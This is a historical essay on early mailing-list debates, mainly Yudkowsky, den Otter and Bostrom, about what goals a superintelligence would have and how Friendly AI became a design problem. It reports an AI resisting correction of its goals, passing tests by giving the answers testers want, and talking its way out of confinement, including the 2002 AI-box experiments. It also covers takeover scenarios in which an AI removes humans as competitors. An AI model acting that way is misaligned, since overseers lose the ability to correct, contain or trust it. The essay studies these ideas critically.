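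Den Otter said that ten more years of life would be worth having if everyone was going to die anyway. Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived about five trillion person-years, from 50,000 years with an average population of 100 million. Ten more years for six billion people would add 60 billion, or about 1%, which he dismissed as a minor fluctuation. By that reasoning, delaying the Singularity by a decade to make it safer would also have mattered little, provided that nothing destroyed the world in the meantime.

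### Who changed course

In the message where he defended the 10%, Yudkowsky predicted that supporters of enhancement "will tend to devote their lives to AI". He said he based this on the available evidence, which was apparently his own case. Den Otter had just called for a project to enhance human intelligence, which amused Yudkowsky because he had written a practical guide to doing that.

He is the only person in this debate whose own writings show such a change, which happened between 1996 and September 1998. Den Otter, Hughes and More still preferred enhancement in the summer of 1999. Brown recommended neural interfaces to den Otter and had high hopes for self-improving programs, but he may well have held both views from the start.

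In September 1998 Yudkowsky argued that designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one, which would favour AI even if nanotechnology posed no danger. The deadline may therefore not have been what changed his mind. He had known about nanotechnology since he was eleven, so it may have influenced him earlier, but in the 1999 messages he mostly used it to argue that there was no time to wait for anything else.

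Yudkowsky found two people to help him act on the decision to build AI first. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The institute's own history describes the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs and doesn't mention any earlier work on enhancement.

On 1 September Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete. He now thought that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed, and that a small private team could therefore design it without first creating an open-source industry. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. The institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

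## Why early advocates expected a machine to find the right goals

An enhanced person would start with human motives. Surgeons might strengthen or distort those motives, but neither they nor anyone who uploaded a brain would have to invent them. A program has no motives until programmers supply some or it works them out itself. By choosing to build AI first, Yudkowsky therefore had to address what goals the machine should have, a question that enhancement had let him avoid.

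At first Yudkowsky hardly questioned whether superintelligences would treat people well. In August 1999 he summed up this early view as "They'll be nice to us". By then he no longer claimed to know what they would do, or even what would be good. He thought the AI should find out what was good, and that its designers should specify as little as possible.

### No Asimov laws

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have three built-in laws. They must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. In a section of *Coding a Transhuman AI* titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", Yudkowsky told programmers never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. He called a rule a coercion if the AI could not have worked it out by its own logic, and he expected coercions to drive the AI insane.

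Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, called this instruction "really silly", and later asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would find arbitrary. Yudkowsky responded with a new version, in which programmers should impose nothing, tell no lies, check the AI's reasoning about goals and make sure it knows it could be wrong, but otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". This version is easier to follow, though the programmers still need a standard for checking the reasoning.

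Michael Lorrey proposed a single rule, that the AI should choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest. He expected such choices to also be the least harmful to others. Yudkowsky replied that this was "exactly wrong" because the rule would only pass Lorrey's moral views on to the machine. Yudkowsky wanted no basic rules, "not even to serve the truth".

Another list member, Rob Harris, suggested giving the AI no wants, so that it would never do anything spontaneously. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine would not rebel or try to dominate people unless somebody programmed it to, since humans have the emotions behind such behavior only because they evolved. But he argued that a machine with no goal would do nothing, not even think about what its goals should be. It needed one initial goal that it could have come up with itself and could later reconsider.

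### The interim goal

In December 1998 Alejandro Dubrovsky asked on the list what chain of logic led Yudkowsky to seek the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with the reasoning he also wanted an AI to follow. It starts with no goals. Either at least one goal has real value or none does. If none does, all actions are equally worthless, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Let u be the probability that something has value, and let a and b be the values of two actions if it does. The difference between the actions is then:

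u × (a − b) + (1 − u) × (0 − 0) = u × (a − b)

The better action is the same for every value of u above zero, so the AI can act as if something matters without having proved it. The last step rests on two claims about the world: that a superintelligence is the best means of finding out what matters, and that it would then act on the answer. Creating a superintelligence therefore becomes the interim goal until somebody knows the real one.

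Yudkowsky's main assumption, which he stated openly, was that moral questions have one right answer, the same for every observer, and that nobody yet knows it. He argued that if he was wrong, there would be no true reason for him not to act as though he were right. That is true, but there would also be no true reason for den Otter not to put his own survival first.

The zeros in the formula are also open to dispute. Many people would go on caring whether their children lived even if they became convinced that no objective value existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superintelligence would be worth 10 if there is a real value for it to find. If there is none, it kills everyone, which people who want to live count as −100. Building it is then worth:

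10u − 100 × (1 − u) = 110u − 100

This is positive only if u exceeds about 0.91. The probability cancels out only for someone who has already decided that only objective value counts.

Even if something has objective value, a superintelligence might not serve it. If the continuation of human life mattered most, for example, a machine could destroy humanity before discovering this.

### Whether an imposed goal would last

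In February 1999 Bostrom suggested a compromise. Programmers could give AIs respect for human rights as a fundamental value, then let them control their own motives once they were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. If there was an objective morality, the AIs would discover it and change their values accordingly.

Yudkowsky said he could accept that as the outcome of a rational debate, but he would worry about the AI's sanity. An AI with the built-in goal of making humans happy would also know that its programmers had given it that goal. From that knowledge it could derive its own version of the goal, probably with slightly different priorities, and the two versions might conflict.

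Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined that he and Bostrom had each built an AI. Both machines try to maximize joy and have the same precautions against harming people. Bostrom's has joy as a fixed initial goal. Yudkowsky's pursues joy because it has reasoned that pleasure is probably linked to what is good. At first they make almost the same choices. Then each redesigns the part of itself that handles goals.

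Yudkowsky had realised that day that a goal could be just a stored shortcut, which saves a mind from working out again why it should do something. He argued that Bostrom's AI might conclude that its initial goal came from a bad shortcut and leave it out of its new design, after which nobody could predict what it would do. Yudkowsky's AI could rebuild its goal, because the reasons for it were spread throughout its knowledge. He acknowledged that his AI would shut down if it didn't think the change through, and that either AI should ask its designers before changing its goals.

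Yudkowsky also had a more general reason to expect imposed goals to fade. In "Singularity Analysis" he argued that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths survive changes in a mind better than lies do. He reasoned that a goal with reasons behind it gains support from everything else the mind knows, while an arbitrary goal that disappears at any stage of the redesign won't come back because nothing else supports it. He gave an 85% chance that there was some point past which the logical goals were certain to prevail, and thought they would almost certainly prevail even if there wasn't. As a precedent, he cited the long tradition of fairly intelligent humans who replaced their evolved goals with their own.

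The precedent is better than the thought experiment, but it involves minds that already had conflicting motives. Someone who takes a vow of celibacy rejects one human desire for the sake of another. An AI with joy as its only final goal would have to judge every redesign by how much joy it would produce, so it should take care to keep that goal. Yudkowsky also admitted he had been "flat wrong" a week earlier about whether an advanced AI would need a goal system at all. That mistake was a good reason to plan for surprises rather than be nearly certain about how such a mind would treat its goals.

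Interim goals also left designers with influence over the AI. Yudkowsky told Bostrom he would much prefer that designers get the goals they wanted by adjusting what the AI knew and how it reasoned. They would still be choosing its goals, only less directly. Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the people who programmed it, since it had to start out as a human creation, no doubt a flawed one.

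### Monkey-men and microbes

Den Otter also expected a superintelligence to reason its way to its goals, and he dreaded the result. On 27 July 1999 he argued that altruism, bonding and honour came from evolution because "tribal monkey-men" were too weak to survive without cooperating. He thought a nearly omnipotent mind wouldn't need these traits and, if rational, would drop them as soon as possible. People would then be "annoying microbes" that could give rise to competitors, and it would remove them.

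More found this puzzling. By the same reasoning, he said, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competing with them. He thought a richer and better educated Africa would add hugely to the world's ideas, goods and services without threatening America or Europe. Similarly, he argued, a superintelligence that turned people into uploads would have more partners for productive exchange.

Den Otter answered that cooperation was for the weak and limited. A superintelligence that wanted help, he argued, could build more computing modules or create another mind, and it could delete any feeling of loneliness. Other minds would therefore have no benefit for it, and their value would be negative because they would use resources and might have hostile goals. A rational being seeks positive value, which he called "eternal bliss", so it would try to limit the number of possible competitors.

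Den Otter had found a real weakness in More's examples. Parents can't manufacture an adult with their child's talents, and Europe can't replace the people of Africa with better workers. A machine that could build a worker for less than the cost of feeding a human might gain more by taking the human's land than by trading for the crops. But den Otter also assumed that the machine would want nothing except its own bliss. If it wanted people to flourish, it would value their existence however little they produced. His argument is also a problem for his own plan, because he expected people who uploaded together to compromise with one another, though each would soon be the kind of mind that has no use for equals.

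Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He agreed that superintelligences would need no company, that they would lose love and honour, and that people would be "bugs" to them. He objected that den Otter kept one evolved emotion, selfishness, after throwing out the rest. Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence" and said that selfishness "takes *work*". He asked den Otter how one would program selfishness and why it was any less arbitrary than honour.

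Den Otter conceded that selfishness might be arbitrary, but argued that it kept you alive and that survival was the prerequisite for everything else. To program selfishness, you would "make survival the Prime Directive". Yudkowsky replied that survival is useful for most goals but not for all. If he wanted to maximize human pleasure, he might do best to die raiding the headquarters of people trying to ban pleasure. Survival was in any case only a means, so den Otter still had to say what it was for.

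Yudkowsky's own claim about altruism was much weaker than it sounded. By altruism he meant making the correct choice, and he specifically excluded kindness and working for the benefit of others. Den Otter said that this was just common sense and that he should find another word. Yudkowsky argued that a selfish mind seeks power for itself, while a simpler one seeks power for anything that shares its goal. He favoured the simpler mind by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the explanation with the fewest assumptions. But den Otter's survival rule doesn't look hard to write either, and Occam's razor helps people choose between explanations of facts. It applies to goals only if there are moral facts for them to match, which was the point in dispute.

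### Fifty-fifty

An AI that was altruistic in this sense might still kill everyone if that was the right thing to do. Yudkowsky admitted in "Singularity Analysis" that he had once promised that superintelligences would be ethical without realising that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

He reduced the matter to three questions. Would the superintelligence need atoms, or anything else in short supply? Would it consider humans valuable? If so, would it force them to upgrade? People would die if it needed scarce resources and did not consider humans valuable. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and they changed from month to month.

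By 1999 he was putting the chance of benevolence at 50%, for want of anything better. The figure is sensitive to what one counts. If the first two questions were independent coin-flips, which is not a calculation he made, the superintelligence would value humans half the time but kill them only a quarter of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Yudkowsky's only outside evidence was the night sky. Some galaxies are so old that other civilisations should have had their own Singularities long ago. If superintelligences wanted resources, they should have spread at the speed of light and consumed the Earth already. If they liked to help younger species, they should have sent robots to do so. Neither had happened. Den Otter suggested that intelligent life might be very rare and humans might be the first. Yudkowsky was 95% certain that they weren't, partly because of his views on consciousness. If den Otter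 was right, though, the absence of alien superintelligences is no evidence about what superintelligences want. Den Otter agreed that the question was unknowable, but thought that a mind acting on reason would be benevolent much less than half the time.

Yudkowsky accepted such odds because he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" rather than human survival. Den Otter described a television interview in which Moravec seemed sincerely to believe it was right for AIs to replace people, and took comfort in the idea that they would remember humans as their parents. Yudkowsky said that if this was true, Moravec was "only half a fanatic". He didn't care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because that was for the first superintelligences to decide. He would oppose Moravec if Moravec tried to program human extinction into an AI, just as he would oppose anyone who programmed in human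 survival no matter what.

### Intelligence without the right goals

Yudkowsky and den Otter tried to infer what a superintelligence would want from its extreme intelligence. Bostrom rejected this inference in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will find excellent ways to lose, and improving the search will not make the program choose winning moves again.

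The thesis, to which Bostrom attached some caveats, is about which minds are possible. It doesn't show that an AI with terrible goals is likely, and an AI that learned its goals from people might well pick up their habit of arguing about right and wrong. But the thesis does mean that a sufficiently intelligent machine isn't guaranteed to end up with the right goals, or with selfish ones.

Den Otter said that even if he was completely wrong about rational motives, there could be "a billion other reasons" for a superintelligence to harm humans. According to Bostrom's paper, for example, minds with very different final goals would have similar intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would still benefit from more computers, and people might be in the way. Den Otter was therefore right that survival would matter to most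 such minds, but it would matter only as a means, as Yudkowsky argued.

The loss was much worse for Yudkowsky because he had no plan for an AI that kept whatever arbitrary goal it started with. "Singularity Analysis" lists this possibility under "Weird motivations", rates it very slightly plausible, and warns against trying to bring it about. By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something people had to design.

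### Testing and containing an AI

Even if nobody could predict an AI's goals, its makers might still watch and correct it. Jeff Davis, another list member, expected a government to do this. On 3 August 1999 he imagined a cautious military project that would wake an artificial mind gradually, inside layers of containment, and withhold new abilities until it had verified its control over the mind. He was uneasy about the idea, because letting the AI reprogram itself seemed incompatible with controlling it.

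Four days later Davis proposed a way around the problem. A program can't outgrow its hardware, so researchers could limit the hardware, learn by experiment how far each version improved, and adjust the program until it behaved reliably. They would give it more hardware only after that.

Yudkowsky replied that a clumsy early seed AI would have spare computing power once its code improved, probably enough to run a mind smarter than a human's. That mind would understand people well enough to find the words that would make them do what it wanted. He also called it a "design fact" that nobody could build a controllable self-modifying system, or get an AI to work without self-modification. He thought an AI that couldn't modify itself would be "dumb as a brick", because self-enhancement had to replace the millions of years of evolution that produced the human mind.

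If both parts of this were true, the designers' only hope would be that the machine found the right goals unaided. Yudkowsky believed it would, or at least that a machine with badly wired motives would never become superintelligent. When Davis suggested that a good AI might be the only defence against a bad one, Yudkowsky answered that a bad AI that posed a serious threat should be fairly hard to design. His answer depended entirely on his theory that arbitrary goals fade.

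His concerns about the limits of testing were well founded. Davis wanted researchers to proceed when the AI gave the answers they wanted, but an AI that had worked out which answers those were would pass. A result for one version also might not hold for the next. Still, Davis wanted to begin with early versions, which would be too weak to deceive anyone. Lenat had kept some control over EURISKO, a program that modified itself, by preventing it from changing part of its code.

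Yudkowsky thought an AI could gain advanced abilities only by enhancing itself, which has turned out to be wrong. Language models can write software and prove theorems, even though companies usually leave their weights unchanged while people use them. The models gain these abilities through training, which engineers set up and run.

### Brown's tool

Billy Brown questioned the need for self-modification eight months before Davis wrote. Brown (1998) agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a seed AI, so he asked why anyone should build one. He proposed using the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI* with three changes. The AI would have a single top-level goal and stop running when it had achieved it. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought. It could write and modify other programs but couldn't recode itself while running.

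Brown expected the result to be a powerful tool, not a sentient being. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but programmers could finish it much sooner because they wouldn't have to solve the problem of consciousness first. People could then use it to start human enhancement soon enough to prevent an AI takeover.

The restrictions are harder to apply than they look. A difficult task breaks into smaller ones, so a program with one goal soon has many subgoals, and a rule that it must stop at the end doesn't limit what it does on the way. A program also improves by noticing which of its methods work, which is already a kind of thinking about its own thought. EURISKO depended on this. As for the third change, Brown said that the tool could help to write better AIs, so its owners could use it to produce the seed AI he wanted to avoid, and somebody else might do so even if they didn't.

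Today's models resemble Brown's tool in some ways. Many work on a task that a person has set and stop when they finish, and they don't rewrite their own weights as they go. But they can examine and correct their own reasoning. So an AI doesn't have to be a seed AI to be useful, though leaving out self-examination, as Brown wanted, might have made it much less useful.

The tool would have bought time for enhancement only if it sped up work on brains more than work on AI. Yudkowsky's surgery would still have required waiting for children to grow up, however good the software became. So far, AI has done much more to speed up AI research than to speed up human enhancement. By March 1999, Brown had stopped worrying. He thought that a seed AI that could improve very quickly would soon move on to technologies so exotic that it wouldn't care about its supply of atoms, and that if improvement was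 slow, no single mind could take over. He concluded that anything that sped up progress was good, because more people would die the longer practical immortality took.

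## How the goals of AI became a design problem

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a seed AI. On 3 September, Natasha Vita-More asked on the Extropians' list whether the institute would do research on the Singularity or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence."

The institute's stated purpose included the word "Friendly", but that is poor evidence of what the founders were thinking in July. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes the wording from an annual tax form, which a charity fills in after the year has ended. By the spring of 2001, Friendly AI was clearly a large part of the work. In a notice published by the Foresight Institute, the founders listed it as one of three subjects they were analysing, along with seed AI and the Singularity, and said they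 were beginning to promote it to other AI projects. They still intended to build the first AI above human level themselves.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In September 2000, a list member who called himself Zero Powers told Yudkowsky that if he were the AI, he would probably resent lesser minds for asking him to spend time on their "puny, little problems".

On 5 September Yudkowsky answered that an evolved human would feel this way because evolution had equipped people to detect cheats and avoid exploitation, but that an AI had no such history. He added that if all final goals were arbitrary, "as seems to be the default scenario", a superintelligence should do what people asked, for lack of anything better to do. A year earlier he had expected a superintelligence to discover what was right. His new answer was incomplete, because a request gives a machine a reason to act only if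 it already has the goal of doing what people ask.

Two days later, Yudkowsky answered Jon Reeves, another list member, who had wondered why an AI would want to be unfriendly when exterminating billions of people would take so much time and energy. Yudkowsky said it would have no such motive. The danger was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter and would use them "for spare parts". If an AI did have the goal of being friendly to humans, he said, it would be because "the programming team put it there". On this view, somebody has to design the goal and can get it wrong.

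Yudkowsky called something an AI wants for its own sake a supergoal, and something it wants only as a means a subgoal. On 24 September he complained that nobody else in the thread bothered to separate the two. Three days later Eugene Leitl argued that a self-improving AI would wipe out its competitors and then "radiate", or branch into many different kinds. Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make branching a useful subgoal, since an AI that wanted to be friendly, to survive or to be happy would have no reason to do it.

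An evolutionary reply is that if an AI makes many copies of itself, and a few change by accident and reproduce faster, those few will eventually outnumber the rest, whatever the original's goals were. Yudkowsky's question is a sufficient objection to Leitl's prediction only if the copies keep their goals.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky spent about eight months on a nearly book-length answer, *Creating Friendly AI*. He circulated a draft in April 2001 and published version 1.0 on 15 June. Most of it concerns how an AI should store, question and revise its goals. It is much less concerned with which goals to choose, as the Alignment Forum's short summary of the same title points out.

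The document begins with the difference between human psychology and an AI's. Suppose somebody punches a robot on the nose. A person would get angry before thinking, because hitting back tended to protect our ancestors. A young AI might only notice that a fist had struck its nose. It could work out that retaliation discourages further punches, but it would retaliate only if this served a goal it already had, and stepping back might serve that goal better. Yudkowsky had already applied this reasoning to rebellion, and it also removes any reason to expect gratitude or mercy from an AI.

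Michael Lorrey had objected in September that humans would create the AI, so it too would be a product of millions of years of evolution. Yudkowsky replied that it would only be the product of beings that evolution had shaped, and needn't share their behaviour. His reply is right about a program written by hand. Lorrey also predicted that the first superintelligence would borrow heavily from the human mind, and on this he was closer to right than Yudkowsky conceded. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up many human habits, though nobody can safely assume that they also pick up the motives behind them.

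Yudkowsky also wanted goals to stay open to correction. In one of his examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of them. When the programmer protests and tries to change the goal, the AI sees no reason to allow it, because a changed goal would mean fewer copies. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat the programmer's words as evidence about what its goal should be. A protest would then be new evidence, and an AI that wants to get the goal right would have a reason to listen.

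Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that it has understood an instruction. Acting on it is worth 10 if the AI is right and −100 if it is wrong. Asking first costs 1, and the AI does nothing if the programmer says no:

Act at once: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

Ask first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

The AI should ask, but with the same payoffs it should stop asking once it is more than 99% sure. If it is sure but wrong, it will ignore its programmers just as firmly as an AI with a fixed goal would. The design therefore depends on the AI judging its own uncertainty well.

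The third main idea was that an AI should recognise its programmers' errors as errors. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want the left, but each group believes its rule prevents accidents. An AI in charge of traffic should find out which side is safer, even if its programmers were all Dexters and the answer is the left. He also wanted the AI to examine where its goals came from and discard any that came from a typing error, since the programmers never meant typing errors to decide anything.

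Errors about values are harder to correct. Yudkowsky proposed aiming for a "truly perfect" Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. It would even redesign itself to follow a better book, *Creating Friendlier AI*, if somebody later wrote one. The AI would still need standards for telling a moral error from an unusual opinion, and he suggested the ones people use as they grow up, such as consistency, correct facts and lack of obvious bias. Two people can meet all these standards and still disagree about a case he mentions, whether to help a dying patient who asks for a lethal injection.

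Yudkowsky did not want to settle such cases with strict rules. One list member, Wilson, remembered a novel in which robots ordered to make humans happy concluded that life itself made people miserable, and killed everyone. Yudkowsky took this as a reason why an AI needs "a grain of common sense". When another member, Emlyn, worried about leaving an AI to make judgement calls, Yudkowsky answered that a successful Friendly AI would not want to exploit loopholes. He argued that if the friendly action was a loophole, closing it would amount to ordering the AI to be unfriendly.

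This argument is persuasive for an AI that really is Friendly, but programmers add strict rules because they aren't sure they have built one. A rule that is slightly wrong for a good AI may stop a bad one. The finished document has chapters on injunctions and on several layers of mistake detection, so Yudkowsky wasn't relying on good intentions alone.

### Why there might be no second attempt

Yudkowsky took several of the document's premises from the argument that AI would overtake human enhancement. He listed self-improvement, the ability to add computing power and the speed of transistors relative to neurons as reasons why AIs might pass the human level very quickly and by an enormous margin. He then ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI is not very intelligent or believes something false. He argued that such measures might work well at first but would fail completely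 in the long run.

The speed of an AI's growth matters because a mistaken goal does harm until somebody corrects it. If an AI keeps growing more powerful during the day its programmers take to notice a mistake, they may no longer be able to fix it. Someone who predicted slow growth, as Hanson did, could reasonably expect to find and fix many errors along the way.

Yudkowsky still believed, as he had told Davis in 1999, that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. When Lorrey proposed limiting what the machine could do in the physical world, Yudkowsky replied that even a single line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory would give it some influence. "One gets it right the first time," he wrote. Getting it right would include designing an AI that could be trusted to recover from its programmers' mistakes.

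Yudkowsky later tested his claim about confinement on people. In March and July 2002 he played a confined AI in typed conversations with two volunteers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, who were supposed to keep it confined but both let it out. The sample is very small, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers. Still, the results count against people's confidence that they could never be persuaded to let an AI out.

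Zero Powers thought it was a tenuous hope that an AI would be smart enough to know its limits and would trust people to add safeguards. Yudkowsky said it should be possible, but only for programmers who really were on the AI's side. He thought programmers who saw the AI as an enemy would lie to it, and that a mind built on lies would break down as it learned the truth. His argument did not depend on the AI returning a favour.

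In 1998, the steady growth of hardware was a reason to expect AI to overtake human enhancement. Once goals are a design problem, that growth also raises a concern about whether an AI will be Friendly. Alex_Altair's *Creating Friendly AI*, another summary of the document, reports its argument that programmers with plenty of computing power can build an AI they only partly understand, but can't make it Friendly this way. Each improvement in hardware therefore makes an AI easier to build relative to a Friendly one.

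### Keeping a goal through every rewrite

A seed AI is supposed to rewrite itself many times, and its goals have to survive each rewrite. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, and that nothing repairs the damage when they change. After n rewrites, the chance that the original goals remain is:

0.99^n

If an AI's goals have a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, they have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, each one would have to be about 99.99% reliable. An engineer checking by hand is unlikely to achieve that, so the AI has to do most of the checking, and it will check well only if it aims to preserve its goals.

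In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that an arbitrary goal would tend to drop out as an AI redesigned itself. He later came to think nearly the reverse, that an AI would usually keep its goals. On his website, he compares such an AI to Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them after taking it. Similarly, a mind that judges a change by its present goals will usually reject one that replaces those goals.

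The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. An AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of its programmers would refuse a pill that made it want anything else. If early goals last, the programmers' first attempt may decide everything that follows, so Yudkowsky needed goals that were both stable and correctable. He tried to achieve this by giving the AI a constant aim of finding out what the programmers meant, while letting its beliefs about the answer change.

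It also applies only to a mind that already judges its actions by a fixed goal. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's later posts, Roko accepted that such a mind would not knowingly change its goal, but had seen no evidence that other minds would become like that as they modified themselves. People have conflicting motives, and sometimes change the motives they judge their actions by. A trained neural network may be more like a person in this respect than like Gandhi in the example. Even a mind that wants to keep its goals can lose them by mistake.

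### What Yudkowsky remembered in 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky recounted this period in a series of blog posts. The GreaterWrong archive (2008) dates "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" to 19 September, "That Tiny Note of Discord" to 23 September and "Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth" to 24 September. He was writing from memory, in some cases about events eleven years earlier. He said that he couldn't bear to reread his old writing, didn't trust his reconstruction, and wasn't sure in what order or in which year things had happened.

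In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to his old argument that one could ignore the possibility that nothing had value. He now thought his main mistake had been to treat "right" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it. He had never examined this assumption because he believed he had proved that the case in which it failed didn't matter.

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubt began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do certain things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". They would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. He was thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would presumably prefer to live whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret helping him, so he began to work out how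 to give an AI a fallback morality, to be used only if it found no true one. He expected this to be a small fix, but he had never before tried to specify a morality in technical detail, and the attempt slowly made the subject less mysterious to him.

He recalled that in 2001 he still presented Friendly AI as a backup for an unlikely event. This let him gradually raise his estimate of the chance that he had been wrong without having to announce it, and he was still in a hurry to start programming. The institute's record is consistent with this. In July 2001, a month after *Creating Friendly AI*, it launched a programming language called Flare as a step toward a superhuman AI, and it did not cancel the project until 2003.

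### The final break

By his own account, Yudkowsky gave up the old belief completely only after he had written a long paper on general intelligence, whose draft he announced in April 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces the change to an unfinished science-fiction story in which a physical effect made a chosen outcome happen without any thought or evolution. He already regarded human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and the imaginary effect gave him a third case to compare with them. He realised that all three push the future into a small range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

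On this view, an AI has a model that predicts the results of its possible actions and a function that scores those results. Nothing in this design makes the function more likely to be the one people would call right. Bostrom later made the same point with his orthogonality thesis.

Yudkowsky then saw the danger in his 1997 design, under which an AI would prepare for whatever turned out to be valuable. Computers and energy are useful for almost any purpose, so the AI would have collected them while it looked for the true goal. If there was no such goal to find, it would have kept collecting them. He thought it would have turned everything within reach into "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", killing everyone.

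Yudkowsky drew the practical conclusion in late 2002, if his recollection is right. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he should have stopped and admitted, "I don't know how to do this yet." Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who solved Friendliness before building a powerful AI would probably finish second. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems could not be separated: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Even if he was right, a rival who ignored Friendliness could still finish first, as Legg had pointed out.

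### Where the dated messages differ

Yudkowsky's writings of 1998 and 1999 show that he knew a superintelligence might kill everyone and thought the risk acceptable. But he later remembered his strategies before 2000 as resting on the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous, which is arguably a less serious mistake.

Yudkowsky also seems to have changed his mind earlier than he recalled. In a September 2000 message to Zero Powers, he called arbitrary goals the default scenario, so by then he did not consider them unlikely. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* similarly thought that most of the change it describes had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. The message and Yudkowsky's recollection can both be accurate if he accepted in 2000 that goals might be arbitrary but only later gave up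 hoping that they weren't.

In 2008 Yudkowsky cited dropping his open-source plan as one sensible change that followed from taking the danger seriously. But in the note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he attributed the change largely to the lower expected cost of a seed AI. In September 2000 he told Samantha Atkins, another list member, that the whole project should cost less than a typical large company had spent preparing its computers for the year 2000. Neither text gives safety as a reason for keeping the code private.

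### Bostrom and the paperclips

Bostrom had been thinking about the goals of superintelligences since at least 1998, when he commented on Vinge for Hanson's discussion. He questioned the idea that nobody could predict anything beyond the Singularity. He argued that people would create the superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence their values, which would then largely determine what the world looked like. His point was about prediction, but it also implies that the choice of values matters more than almost anything else the creators do.

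Bostrom's 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" warned that a superintelligence whose top goal was to make paperclips might convert the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It would do this without misunderstanding anything or reasoning badly. Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence that began with a friendly top goal would not deliberately get rid of it, since a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not really a friend. He still thought there was a case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. He thus kept Yudkowsky's earlier ordering without the belief that had made it seem safe.

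Yudkowsky's next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), dealt with the content of the goal. It suggested that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The AI should understand that Fred wants box B. This extends the traffic example to everything people want, but the idea is much harder to apply to a wish that doesn't depend on a simple fact. Yudkowsky warned that the document would soon be out of date.

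In 1998, Yudkowsky told programmers not to impose their opinions on an AI, because it would find the truth without them. By 2004, he thought an AI would look for what people really wanted only if somebody designed it to. In the post *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he still insisted that programmers should not fill an AI with whatever they think are good ideas, such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy.

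### Who raised the problem first

Yudkowsky raised the question of goals in his first design, in September 1998, because anyone designing a mind has to say something about what it will try to do. But his answer made the question seem easy, and other people saw the danger in that answer before he did. Broderick, Bostrom, Hughes and den Otter had all challenged him by the end of July 1999. Den Otter wanted to survive whatever a superintelligence might conclude about the meaning of life. The objection Yudkowsky imagined Atkins making in 2000 was the one den Otter had made to him a year earlier.

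The recollections don't credit any of these critics, but that is only weak evidence that they had no influence, since people often forget where an idea came from. *Creating Friendly AI* includes answers to questions that Yudkowsky had heard on mailing lists over the years, and in April 2001 Yudkowsky asked readers of the draft to check these answers before sending comments, so the critics affected at least the document. The September 2000 thread probably didn't prompt the document, because eight months of work before April 2001 means that it was begun around August 2000.

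Believing that AI would overtake human enhancement did not by itself lead people to see its goals as a problem. Yudkowsky had believed in self-improving AI for about four years before he treated its goals as something to design, and Moravec apparently welcomed the prospect of AIs replacing people. Den Otter and Bostrom could say that a superintelligence might have the wrong values without mentioning source code. But the argument that a machine could improve itself very quickly shaped the design problem, because it implied that the machine's goals would have to survive thousands of rewrites and that its makers might get no second attempt.

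## Enhancement returns as a safety proposal

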